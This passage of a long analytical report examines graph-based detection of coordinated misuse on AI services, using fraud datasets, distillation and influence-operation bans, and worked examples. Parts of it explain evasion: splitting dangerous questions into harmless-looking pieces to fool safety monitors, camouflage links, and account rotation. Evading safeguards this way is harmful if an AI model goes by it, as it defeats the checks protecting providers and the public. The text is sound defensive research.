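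Their alternative keeps the details separate. It follows paths through the network, such as from a claim to a policyholder to that person's address, and gives a tree model the features of every node on the path. It matched or beat the best existing methods on two insurance datasets, one public and one private.

Vandervorst and colleagues also argue that their design can't do worse than trees without link features, since the trees can ignore those features. This seems right about what the model can express, but a model can still do worse on new cases if it has learned accidental patterns from the link features.

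*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports a large drop of this sort for a different model on Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions. Its scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. A random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) scored about 0.82 using only the transactions' features. Adding the output of a graph neural network lowered its score to 0.70. Replacing that network with a similar one that didn't use the links lowered the score by only another 0.018, so the links helped, but far too little to offset the drop from adding the network's output.

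The comparison may understate the value of links in general. Elliptic's published features already include summaries of each transaction's immediate neighbours, so the random forest may have had some information about links even without a graph. If so, the result is consistent with the finding in *GADBench* that simple summaries of neighbours work better than a graph network.

*FinFraudBench* (2026) compares several families of graph models on financial fraud, along with models that don't use graphs. Its main results come from balanced test sets, where fraud is about as common as honest activity. Those results are a fair comparison of the models, but weak evidence of how precise they would be on a service where misuse is rare.

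Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan write that graph structure significantly improves the detection of fake accounts, which is a more optimistic view than these benchmark results support. Both can be right, because fake accounts can have convincing profiles, which makes their links more useful for detection, whereas a payment or an insurance claim often has informative features of its own. An AI service has both kinds of case. Illicit distillation may leave traces in a single account's requests, while the letters in the tram example look ordinary until someone compares the accounts.

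### When investigators find offenders by following links

Most of this evidence depends on labels, and many labels exist because an investigator followed a link. This can make offenders appear strongly clustered even if they don't cluster at all.

Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts with ten links each, 500 of the accounts are guilty, and links have nothing to do with guilt. Investigators know 20 of the offenders, check all 200 of their neighbours and find ten more. That 5% hit rate is what they would expect from checking accounts at random. But the provider's records now contain 30 guilty accounts with at least ten links among them. Chance alone would produce only 0.44 links among 30 accounts, so if the provider treats all other accounts as harmless, it will measure a dyadicity of about 23, when the true value is 1.

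A model trained on these records will weight links to known offenders heavily. Investigators who use the model will then check even more of their neighbours, and the next set of labels will seem to confirm the model.

Following links can also affect the investigator's judgement. Someone who knows that an account shares a card with a banned one may read an ambiguous request as misuse. At Tuenti, staff normally looked at a user's friends when deciding whether the account was fake, so even the results from their random samples may not have been fully independent of the links.

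The insurance data have the same weakness. The insurer investigated less than 1% of claims each year and chose them partly by whether a party to the claim was connected to a known fraud. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. In their model built from neighbourhood facts alone, whether a claim had a known fraud nearby helped to predict whether the insurer had investigated it, but not whether it was fraudulent. This suggests that the rule partly reflected the insurer's habits. The link may still be informative, since a closely related measure, the share of known frauds nearby, did help to predict fraud.

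The comparison between fraudulent and cleared claims is more reliable, because investigators had examined both kinds. If the insurer chooses claims to investigate because they are linked to fraud, some of the claims it clears will have those links too, and they will lower the measured homophily. A provider can make its own measurement of homophily more reliable in the same way, by recording which accounts it clears and never counting an unexamined account as harmless.

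Labels in public datasets can inflate a model's test score. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe research that counts an account as fake if the platform later deleted it and as real if it survived. If the platform deletes groups of linked accounts, a model that rediscovers those groups will score well even if it has only learned the platform's method.

A detection method can avoid learning from biased labels by not using any. Šubelj, Furlan and Bajec (2011), in *An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis*, built networks of drivers and vehicles from police reports of collisions. Their system looks for suspicious structures in these networks, then scores the people in them using expert knowledge, such as the observation that staged accidents often happen late at night and involve many passengers. This keeps past investigations out of the scores,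 but checking the scores still requires sound labels.

Simulated data can show how large the bias might be. Campo and Antonio's program gives each simulated claim a true label and, if the claim was investigated, a separate label for the finding. It can also generate fraud that has no connection to the network. A researcher could use that fraud to measure how much homophily a given investigation policy makes appear when there is none, but not how much exists on a real service.

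### How random audits would correct the labels

To find out whether real offenders cluster, a provider has to investigate some accounts chosen at random. In the example with 10,000 accounts, a random audit would find that about 5% are guilty. Neighbours of known offenders are guilty at the same rate, so the provider would learn that the links don't help it find offenders.

A purely random audit is inefficient if guilt is rare. If one account in 1,000 is guilty, investigators would have to check about 50,000 accounts to find 50 offenders. A random audit of 10% of accounts would also include both ends of only 1% of links, so in the example with 120 links between guilty accounts, it would find about one.

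Investigators can do less work if they divide the accounts into groups, sample each group at random at a different rate, and correct for the different rates afterwards. Suppose 2,000 of a service's 100,000 accounts are linked to a known offender. Investigators check 500 of these and find 25 guilty accounts, then check 2,000 of the other 98,000 and find four.

| | Linked to a known offender | Not linked |
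|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Accounts checked | 500 | 2,000 |
| Guilty accounts found | 25 | 4 |
| Share guilty | 5% | 0.2% |
| Estimated guilty accounts in total | 100 | 196 |

The raw findings suggest that 86% of offenders (25 of 29) have a link to a known offender. Correcting for the sampling rates lowers the estimate to 34%. The links are still very informative, since guilt is 25 times as common among the linked accounts, but following links only from known offenders would miss about two thirds of the offenders.

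The estimate for the unlinked accounts is rough because it depends on four cases. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500, and the provider would have to check many more accounts to narrow this range. It could also sample more heavily from unlinked accounts whose own scores are high, as long as every account has some known chance of selection.

The audit also has to keep the investigators' judgement separate from the links. One investigator could decide each case on the account's own behaviour, without knowing which group it came from, and a second could then add the evidence from links. In the tram example, the first investigator would probably clear all ten accounts, so a fully blind audit would miss some coordinated misuse. A fairer test would give investigators random sets of accounts, some with shared cards or addresses and some without, and have them compare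 the requests without knowing which sets were linked.

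## Does the method catch coordinated misuse of AI services?

No AI provider appears to have published a random audit of its accounts or any other test of guilt-by-association scoring. Most of the public evidence comes from reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe networks they banned in 2026. Links between accounts helped their investigators work out which accounts belonged together and who was behind them. None of the reports shows whether automatically smoothing scores across linked accounts would find networks that the investigators miss.

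### Distillation campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported different evidence for each developer.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main evidence that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to individual researchers |
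| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Metadata, technical infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The shared payments and synchronised traffic in the DeepSeek case link accounts to each other, as an account graph does. The evidence against Moonshot and MiniMax mostly links accounts to a company. It can identify who runs a suspicious group of accounts, but it doesn't show how Anthropic found the group. The match with MiniMax's product plans is especially useful because those plans are independent of Anthropic's account records.

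Moonshot reached Claude by several routes, using hundreds of accounts of several types. According to Anthropic, this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Accounts of different types probably have fewer records in common. For instance, if a customer reaches Claude through a cloud company, that company may handle the billing, so Anthropic would have no payment card to compare.

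In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and ran through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

Anthropic could therefore identify thousands of accounts as one group, but that group wasn't the whole operation. The company doesn't say whether it had recorded any links between the two pools before the ban. If it had recorded none, smoothing could not have spread suspicion from one pool to the other, whatever the value of λ. But the move may have created a link, because when traffic stops in one pool and similar traffic soon starts in another, the two probably have a common source.

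Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so payment and login records might identify only a proxy reseller that served several labs. Smoothing could still raise the right accounts' scores, because all three labs were breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also tries to attribute such traffic to a specific organisation, which lets it act against a whole campaign.

### How busy the accounts were

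Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the traffic per account in three of the campaigns.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

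A monitor that checks accounts one at a time could flag 850 requests a day, but six would not stand out because many ordinary customers send that many. The averages may include some very busy accounts, and the accounts may also have carried other customers' requests. Even so, a limit on requests per account would probably have missed much of Moonshot's traffic, so links between accounts can help more in detecting a campaign like this than in detecting Alibaba's.

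The content of Moonshot's requests may not have helped much in detecting the misuse either. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from users of its own chatbot to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Many of these requests would look like ordinary use because the chatbot's users wrote them.

The fake dating apps that Anthropic shut down posed a similar problem. Their operator used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks under the names of more than 4,700 invented people. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic, no single exchange showed that the apps were deceiving their users for money. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks. Anthropic says it often stops such accounts through its broader measures against account abuse, but it doesn't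 say how much those measures rely on links between accounts.

### Distillers that an account graph can't reach

SenseTime, another of the seven labs, trained on conversations with Claude it bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. A graph of Anthropic's accounts could at best lead to those intermediaries, because SenseTime didn't need an account of its own to get this data.

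According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to MiniMax's own. Links between accounts might reveal everything the shell company controlled, but not who owned it.

A single provider also sees only its own accounts. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warn that distillers deliberately spread their work over several providers and routes of access. Some requests pass through intermediaries that automatically obscure details about the user, which would make the metadata Anthropic found so useful less informative. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It now shares technical indicators with other labs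 and cloud providers, which could reveal links that none of them can see alone.

Outsiders can't check most of these attributions, because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, reports them as allegations. The three US agencies accuse many of the same companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. This supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the targeted companies.

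Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from linking accounts. The reduction is also hard to measure, because a distiller who moves to accounts that Anthropic doesn't recognise would drop out of any count of known campaigns.

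### Influence campaigns on ChatGPT

OpenAI has published several reports about groups of accounts it banned for running influence campaigns. The reports describe the operators' activity in detail but give much less information about how OpenAI found the accounts.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Both clusters' operators wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Many innocent people do the same, so these shared habits are weak evidence that any two accounts belong to the same operation.

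The first cluster's operators asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about their campaigns, and OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private company with government clients. The reports discussed separating accounts' activities to keep social media platforms from noticing the coordination, so the operators already knew that platforms look for links between accounts. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were in either cluster, or whether it found them through such links, their prompts or an outside tip.

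OpenAI gives more detail on how it connected the second cluster to a wider network on X, whose accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. One of those accounts reposted text that a banned ChatGPT account had written. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. This is weak evidence by itself, but every account that quoted the post appeared to be fake and had been created in late 2025. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably part of one operation, which seems reasonable. However, the accounts that spread the claims about stolen data don't appear to have posted text from ChatGPT, so a graph of ChatGPT accounts would not have included them.

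OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns a cluster of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated posts on social media. OpenAI found that one operator wrote posts for a German-language Telegram channel and another made logos for that channel and about a dozen others. Both operators also produced material about the institute. Work for the same little-known channel is much better evidence of a connection than a shared language. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether this overlap helped it find the accounts or only understand them afterwards. It also doesn't say how many accounts were in the cluster.

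Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute objected that other people's use of its publications isn't in itself evidence of coordination. This is true of any link based on similar content. But OpenAI had more evidence than citations, because some of the posts the banned accounts wrote appeared under the institute's name and logo. OpenAI says it can't determine how the Russian operators, the institute and the people who represented it in Israel were related.

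### One account behind many

A large operation may have only a few accounts with an AI provider. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a single ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to a person in Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help editing status reports on an effort that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. OpenAI learned about the network from what this one user wrote. In a graph of ChatGPT accounts, the whole operation might appear as one account with no links.

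The same report describes a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to be in different parts of the world then posted them. The operator in the tram example spreads the work over ten AI accounts. Here, the provider can see a whole batch in one account, but the social media platforms have to connect the posts. A provider that looks only for groups of AI accounts would miss this kind of coordination, though a careful reading of one account might reveal it.

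A link to an operation also doesn't prove that a person knew about it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian campaign hired researchers in Latin America who apparently believed they were doing honest work. If they had used ChatGPT for that work, their accounts could have been strongly linked to the operators' accounts.

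OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 20,000 accounts in a week would take about 3,300 hours, or more than 80 people working full time, so OpenAI must automate much of this work or decide on whole groups at once. 新智元 interprets OpenAI's statement to mean that one exposed account can get all the accounts connected to it banned. That is consistent with guilt-by-association scoring, but also with a simple rule such as banning every account that uses a certain payment card.

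### What a provider gains by combining requests

Experiments can measure what the case reports omit, at least under artificial conditions. In their 2025 benchmark on covert misuse, Brown and colleagues tested how much it helps to judge a user's requests together. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that strong models could answer, well-guarded models refused, and weaker models usually got wrong. This left 50 questions on biology and some on cybersecurity. They then had a weak model split the questions into harmless-looking parts, as an attacker might.

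The monitors had to distinguish these parts from parts of less dangerous questions on similar subjects. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model made to recognise unsafe requests, had an AUROC of 0.60 when it judged the parts one at a time. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its AUROC to 0.76.

For each user, the researchers then kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and gave them to a model together. This retains older evidence that a monitor keeping only the latest requests would lose. The table compares the AUROC of the two approaches.

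| Model | Requests judged separately | User's most suspicious requests judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more, probably because it was better at recognising how the requests fit together. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better still.

The smaller model's gain is surprisingly small. If its scores followed bell curves and its errors were independent, averaging the scores of four harmful requests would raise the AUROC from 0.76 to about 0.92. The comparison isn't exact, since harmful users in the benchmark also sent harmless requests, but it suggests that the model often made the same mistake on related requests, which combining scores can't correct.

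Brown and colleagues created their users by drawing between 10 and 400 requests at random from the two sets of questions. Real customers ask about many other things, and real attackers don't send their requests in random order, so the figures may not carry over to a live service. Adding more harmless requests to the harmful users' histories made every monitor less precise.

The benchmark assumes that the provider can trace every request to one user. For an attacker with ten accounts, its results therefore show only what the provider could achieve if it linked all ten and no other accounts. The provider would lose evidence if it missed one of them. Wrongly linking a stranger's account would add that person's requests, which, if harmless, would probably reduce precision in the same way as the harmless requests in the test.

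The results support combining requests more directly than they support smoothing scores. Smoothing can't expose the ten tram accounts while their individual scores are all low, but a monitor that reads their requests together could detect the forty letters from different residents. Links between accounts might therefore be more useful for deciding which requests to read together than for averaging scores.

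### Software that rotates accounts

Some software makes it harder to trace requests to one user. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into independent APIs. The projects contained 1,588 paths by which a request could reach one of 64 services. On 304 of these paths (19.1%), the software could select or rotate accounts. An operator who supplies several accounts can spread requests across them and use the free allowance of each.

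About 93% of the projects were created in 2026, so either this kind of software is spreading quickly or new projects are quickly replacing old ones. Of the 62 services with available terms, 35 restrict using several accounts or repeatedly claiming free access.

The 19.1% is a share of paths in software, not of accounts or traffic. One popular project may carry far more requests than hundreds of others combined, and some people who install a project with account rotation may have only one account. The study therefore shows that account rotation is common in these projects, but it doesn't measure how many networks they create on any service or how many of those networks providers catch.

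### How a provider could measure the benefit

Published cases can't show how often smoothing is right. Anthropic says it selected its September cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. Providers also can't describe networks they never found, and they have little reason to publish an investigation that found the linked accounts belonged to innocent colleagues. No provider appears to have published how many harmless accounts automatic smoothing flags, which is needed to calculate precision, or an estimate of how many guilty accounts it misses, which is needed to calculate recall. Providers also don't appear to have published how much smoothing adds to the best score without links.

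A provider could measure all three by comparing the two scores on the same records. It would take its records up to a certain date, calculate each account's own score and smoothed score, and list the 1,000 accounts that rank highest on each. Investigators would then check random samples from four groups of accounts, which are those on both lists, those only on the own-score list, those only on the smoothed-score list, and those on neither. They wouldn't know which group an account came from, and they would compare sets of accounts as well as single ones.

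Suppose the service has a million accounts, and 600 accounts are on both lists. The investigators might find the following:

| Group | Accounts | Checked | Guilty among those checked | Estimated guilty in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 600 | 100 | 60 | 360 |
| Own score only | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |
| Smoothed score only | 400 | 200 | 70 | 140 |
| On neither list | 998,600 | 5,000 | 5 | About 1,000 |

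Reviewing the accounts with the highest own scores would find an estimated 420 guilty accounts, a precision of 42%. The same number of reviews using smoothed scores would find an estimated 500, a precision of 50%. Smoothing would therefore catch a net of about 80 more offenders, but it would miss 60 that the accounts' own scores had caught.

Recall is much harder to estimate. From these figures, smoothing appears to catch about 32% of all guilty accounts, but this estimate depends on the five offenders that investigators found among 5,000 accounts on neither list. Because that number is so small, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 57%. The comparison between the methods is more certain, because both miss every offender on neither list. However many of those there are, smoothing catches 500 offenders for every 420 caught using the accounts' own scores, or about 19% more. A provider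 could therefore learn whether links help well before it knows how much misuse it is missing.

If the 70 guilty accounts in the third group all belong to one network, smoothing has worked only once and might not help find the next ten networks. The results should therefore include how many separate networks each score found and how many of those had no member the provider already knew about.

A further test could show whether the benefit comes from which accounts are linked. The provider would shuffle the links so that every account keeps the same number of them but has different neighbours, then calculate the smoothed scores again. If the shuffled links worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would come from something else, such as guilty accounts tending to have many links.

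The fairest comparison for automatic smoothing is with current practice, in which investigators follow links by hand once they have found an offender. Smoothing is worth using only if it finds more offenders, finds them sooner or saves work. A provider could test this by dividing the linked groups of accounts at random between two teams, one working as usual and the other also seeing the smoothed scores. The provider would then compare how many networks each team found, how many requests those networks sent before they were banned and how many harmless accounts each team restricted.

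Alibaba's move to a second pool shows how such a trial could go wrong. If the team with smoothed scores bans a pool and the operator moves to accounts in the other team's half, misuse would fall in the first half and rise in the second, and smoothing would seem to have prevented misuse that it only displaced. The provider would have to track operators as well as accounts, and count total misuse across both halves.

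Providers have good reason not to reveal which links they use, because offenders could then avoid those links. But a provider could publish the precision of both scores and the number of networks found without naming any type of link. It would need to repeat the measurement regularly, because results from the first few months would mostly describe offenders who hadn't yet changed their links in response.

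## How does deliberate linking hide guilty accounts?

An offender who knows that a provider follows links can keep their accounts from sharing anything the provider records, or can link them to harmless accounts. Without links, each account keeps its own score, so smoothing has no effect. Camouflage links, which join a guilty account to a harmless one, can do more damage because they can push the guilty account's smoothed score well below its own score.

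### Accounts that share nothing

If the ten accounts in the tram example shared no recorded item, each would keep its own score whatever the value of λ, and proof against one would not change the other nine scores.

The method can fail even if some links remain. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts and links arise between them at random. With an average of two links per account, about 800 of the accounts form one connected group, and suspicion can spread from any of them to the rest. With an average of half a link, the accounts form only small groups, and a known offender leads to just one other account on average. A standard result about random graphs is that a large connected group forms only when the average exceeds one link per account. Real accounts often share items in clumps, such as twenty accounts on one card, so the change would probably be more gradual in practice.

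### Fake accounts on Renren

Offenders may have no links to each other even when they aren't trying to hide. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 fake accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had banned since 2008. Most had no friendship with another fake account. The paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and 80% in another.

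Even the fakes that were friends with other fakes didn't form tight clusters. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with ordinary users. Every connected group had more links to ordinary users than internal ones, so a method that looks for tight clusters of fakes would have missed them all.

Yang and colleagues concluded that most friendships between fakes were accidental. In a sample of 1,000 fakes from the largest group, these friendships had formed at random points in each account's life, whereas an operator who wanted to connect the accounts would probably have done so at the start. The operators' software looked for popular users to befriend. Some fakes had become popular, and fakes accept almost every request. The operators apparently had little reason to connect their own accounts, since they wanted to reach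 real people.

The way some of the fakes were found may make them look more isolated than they were. About 100,000 came from the researchers' own detector, which treated an account as more suspicious if its friends rarely knew each other, so it would tend to miss close-knit fakes. But Renren had found the other 560,000 with earlier methods, such as keyword filters and user reports, that don't depend on who is friends with whom. The finding therefore probably holds for most of these accounts, though it covers only one network in the years before 2011.

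Renren could still find these accounts through their own behaviour. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, Yang and colleagues set simple thresholds for how often an account sent friend requests, what share people accepted and how many of the account's friends knew each other. The thresholds caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real accounts. A fake on Renren had to approach many strangers, most of whom refused. An account that asks an AI model for five letters to the council shows no such pattern, so an AI service may have less evidence to use when links are missing.

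### Missing friendships, shared content

Whether links between accounts are missing also depends on what the provider records. In a longer study with the same title, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) looked at 237,205 fake Renren accounts that had posted links to blogs or videos before Renren banned them. They connected two fakes if both had posted at least one identical item, and 97% of the fakes had a connection to another fake. When they required two fakes to have posted exactly the same set of items, more than half still had a connection.

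This is good evidence that accounts without friendships can leave other traces of coordination, but weaker evidence that a provider could use those traces. The graph contained only known fakes, so the study doesn't show how many ordinary users had posted the same items and would have been connected to the fakes. A quarter of the fakes had posted only one item, so even a perfect match could mean only that both accounts had posted the same popular video. Under the looser rule, about nine in ten fakes fell into one giant group, which may well have included the accounts of several operators.

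### How many links does a method need?

*Comparative Analysis of Graph-Based Methods for Detecting Coordinated Cryptocurrency Scam Networks* (Ogogo, 2026), a master's thesis, tested nine ways of finding bots among 5,000 accounts from a public Twitter dataset. Only 313 follow links connected the accounts, and 94.3% of them followed nobody else in the sample. A model that used only the accounts' own tweets had an AUROC of 0.691, and none of the methods that used links did better. Two methods that used only an account's position in the network scored about 0.51, barely better than guessing.

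Ogogo then built an artificial network of the same size with 18,065 links. On this network, a simple graph neural network reached an F1 score of 0.945, compared with 0.460 for the model without links. Ogogo concludes that graph methods start to help at some density (the share of all possible links that exist) between 0.0000125 and 0.000723.

The comparison supports the idea that a method needs enough links, but the threshold is of little use to a provider. Ogogo tested only two densities, one 58 times the other, and designed the artificial network so that 65% of links joined accounts of the same kind. A real network might have just as many links, but much less informative ones. Links in the Twitter sample were also scarce because Ogogo drew the accounts at random from a much larger network, not because the bots had avoided each other.

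Density also depends on the size of the network. The artificial network had about 3.6 links per account. A service with a million accounts and the same number of links per account would have a density of 0.0000036, which is below the level at which Ogogo found no benefit. The average number of links per account is a better guide than density. It was 0.06 in the Twitter sample.

### Camouflage in the three-account example

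In the worked example of smoothing, accounts A, B and C are all linked to each other, and their own scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. With λ = 1, their smoothed scores are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.45, so the provider flags all three at its threshold of 0.4. Now assume one operator runs all three accounts and all are guilty.

Suppose each of them gains one link of weight 1 to a separate harmless account, which has an own score of 0 and no other links. The harmless account's smoothed score is then the average of 0 and its guilty neighbour's score, or half the neighbour's score. A now has three links, so its own score and its three neighbours' scores each get a weight of one quarter. The same goes for B and C. Writing A, B and C for the smoothed scores gives

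- A = (0.9 + B + C + ½A) ÷ 4
- B = (0.3 + A + C + ½B) ÷ 4,

with B and C equal by symmetry. The solution is in the second row of the table, and the same method gives the third.

| Camouflage links per guilty account | A | B and C | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A, B and C |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | A |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | None |

If each guilty account has one camouflage link, the provider catches only A, which it would have caught even without smoothing. If each has two, the provider misses A as well, even though A's own score is 0.9.

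Smoothing never changes the total score of a connected group, so any score the guilty accounts lose moves to the harmless ones. The three guilty accounts start with a total score of 1.5. They lose 0.5 of it when each has one camouflage link and 0.75 when each has two.

The provider could flag B and C again in the last row by lowering the threshold to about 0.2, but that would also flag every unlinked customer whose own score is above 0.2. A harmless unlinked customer with an own score of 0.3 now ranks above B and C, although all three have behaved equally suspiciously.

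The effect could be larger on a real service, where a harmless account often has harmless neighbours that keep its score near 0. If its score stayed at exactly 0, one camouflage link per guilty account would lower the scores as much as two do in the table.

Other guilt-by-association methods have the same weakness to varying degrees. In the belief propagation example, a link to an account with a 0.9 probability of guilt raises a neutral account to 0.74, and a second link to an account with a 0.1 probability brings it back to 0.5. In the BiRank example, an account that shares a card with a known offender scores 0.425, but also sharing another item with one harmless account lowers its score to 0.30. Label propagation is more resistant, because a harmless account that the provider has not labelled, and that has no other links, takes on its neighbour's score. Camouflage lowers scores under label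 propagation only if it creates a path to an account the provider has labelled harmless.

### Why strong smoothing makes camouflage worse

A higher λ strengthens camouflage links along with all the others. The total suspicion that leaves the guilty accounts is

λ × the sum, over all camouflage links, of weight × (guilty account's smoothed score − harmless account's smoothed score).

When λ is low, little suspicion spreads from A to the accounts linked to it. When λ is very high, every account in the connected group ends up with the average of the group's own scores, which each harmless account lowers. The table shows A's smoothed score.

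| Smoothing strength λ | No camouflage links | One per guilty account | Two per guilty account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With one camouflage link per guilty account, A stays above the threshold of 0.4 only if λ is below about 1.2. With two links, λ must be below about 0.6.

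Lowering λ can keep A above the threshold, but it can't get B and C back above it. Without camouflage, B and C cross the threshold once λ reaches ⅓, but with one camouflage link each, their scores stay below about 0.32 at any λ. The provider needs fairly strong smoothing to spread suspicion from A to B and C, but smoothing that strong also spreads it on to the harmless accounts.

A provider that tunes λ on past offenders who didn't use camouflage will therefore tend to choose a value that is too high for offenders who do.

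### A limit on how many fakes can escape

Research on fake accounts offers some reassurance, because it limits how many can escape when links to honest users are scarce. The limit applies to methods that spread trust from verified accounts. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, proved that the number of fakes their method accepts, for each link between a fake and an honest user, grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of honest users. Cao and colleagues proved a similar result for SybilRank, the system that Tuenti tested. If fakes have g links to honest users in a network of n accounts, the number of fakes that rank above honest users is at most proportional to

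g × log n.

The trust that SybilRank spreads from verified accounts can reach the fakes only through the g links. SybilRank stops after a number of rounds proportional to log n. By then honest users have nearly equal trust per friend, but the fakes as a whole have received less than their share. If the operator creates more fakes without adding links to honest users, the same trust is divided among more accounts, and most fakes rank below the honest users.

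In an artificial network with a million honest users, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per link. At that rate, an operator with 100 links could get about 1,000 fakes accepted, however many they created. Network size matters much less than the number of links, because the number of fakes accepted per link grows with the logarithm of the number of users, which rises by only half between a million users and a billion.

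No method of this type can do much better. Yu explains in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that if an operator adds only a few fakes per link, the network still looks like one with only honest users. So the number of fakes that escape detection must grow at least in proportion to the number of links.

The limit is little help against small campaigns, or when fakes have many links to honest users. At 10 fakes per link, a single link to an honest user could let all ten accounts in the tram example escape. If fakes have more than one such link for every ten accounts, the limit exceeds the number of fakes, so all of them could escape. The fakes in Renren's largest group had about 155 links each to ordinary users.

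In a simulation by Cao and colleagues, performance fell as links increased. They attached 5,000 fake accounts to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 links between the two groups, or 0.3 per fake, SybilRank had an AUROC of only about 0.7, though it still did better than the other methods compared.

### What the limit assumes

The proofs assume that fake accounts have few links to honest users. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues intended each link to represent trust between people who know each other in real life, such as coworkers or relatives. Cao and colleagues argue that operators who produce fakes cheaply and in bulk can't befriend many real users. Boshmaf and colleagues disagree, saying that simple social engineering is enough to befriend a large number. The Renren figures support Boshmaf and colleagues, at least for networks where people accept strangers as friends.

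Another assumption is that honest users form one well-connected network, in which a short random walk can end almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues tested this on three real networks with up to nearly a million members and found that 10 to 20 steps were usually enough. Cao and colleagues also assume in their theorem that fake accounts link to honest users at random.

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) criticised both assumptions. They compared four methods, including SybilLimit, and found that all of them essentially detect the community around a trusted account. An honest user in a different community can therefore look much like a fake.

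To test this, they created a network of 512 honest users and attached 256 fakes to it through 40 links. They then rearranged the links among the honest users, keeping the number of links the same, until the users formed two nearly separate communities. The AUROC of every method fell close to 0.5. In eight real networks with simulated fakes, the methods also did worse the more clearly the honest users divided into communities, with a correlation of −0.81. Eight networks are a small sample, but the controlled experiment showed the same pattern.

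Another experiment kept the number of links between fakes and honest users constant and changed only where the links went. The methods were less accurate when the links were closer to the trusted account. In a network of Facebook users at one graduate school, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means the methods tended to rank fakes as more trustworthy than real users. A limit based on the number of links can therefore be too optimistic if the offender can partly control where the links go.

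SybilRank, which came two years later, avoids part of this problem by starting from many verified accounts in different communities. Cao and colleagues report that it became only moderately less accurate when the fakes' links were closer to those accounts. Even so, the limit probably can't protect an AI service much. A shared network address isn't a sign of trust, and many honest customers may share no recorded item with any verified account. They would receive no trust, just like a fake with no links to honest users.

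### Tests with manipulated links

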